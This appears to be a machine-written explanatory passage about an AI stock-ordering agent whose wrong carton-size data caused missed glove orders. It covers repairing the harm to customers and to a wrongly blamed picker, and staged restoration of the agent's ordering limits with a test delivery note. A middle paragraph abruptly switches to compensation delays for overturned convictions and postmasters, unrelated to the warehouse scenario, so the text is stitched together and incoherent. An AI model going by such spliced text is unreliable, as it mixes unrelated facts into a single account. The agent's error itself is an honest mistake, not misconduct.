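The nine missing orders are the easiest to overlook, because the log contains nothing about them. The agent reorders gloves when the table lists fewer than 50, and the table listed 66, so it placed no order. Somebody has to reapply the reorder rule to the corrected figures to find such cases. The promises come first in the table because a customer may be expecting a delivery tomorrow.

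The manager calls the three customers that day, and tells the picker in person and in writing that the gloves were never missing. Neither should have to apply for this. The Justice Gap reports that 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice asking for information that would help decide whether to quash their convictions. A lawyer for claimants put this down to trauma, fear and mistrust. Those who claimed compensation waited an average of 143 days for a fixed offer, against a target of 30, and 450 days for a full assessment. An organisation that already has the records can do much of the work itself. If the size of the harm is uncertain, it can pay what a court would award at the top of the appropriate range, as the inquiry recommended for postmasters.

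**The manager restores the agent's authority in stages.** For two weeks the agent may only propose orders for the 30 products, while the clerk counts every delivery from that supplier. If the counts match, it may order up to £500 at a time for a month, and after that up to its old limit of £2,000. Matching counts show that the agent now has the right carton size, but not that it would notice the next change. So before the last stage, the manager gives a separate copy of the agent a delivery note with a different carton size. If the copy enters the delivery using the old size, a person keeps ordering those 30 products.
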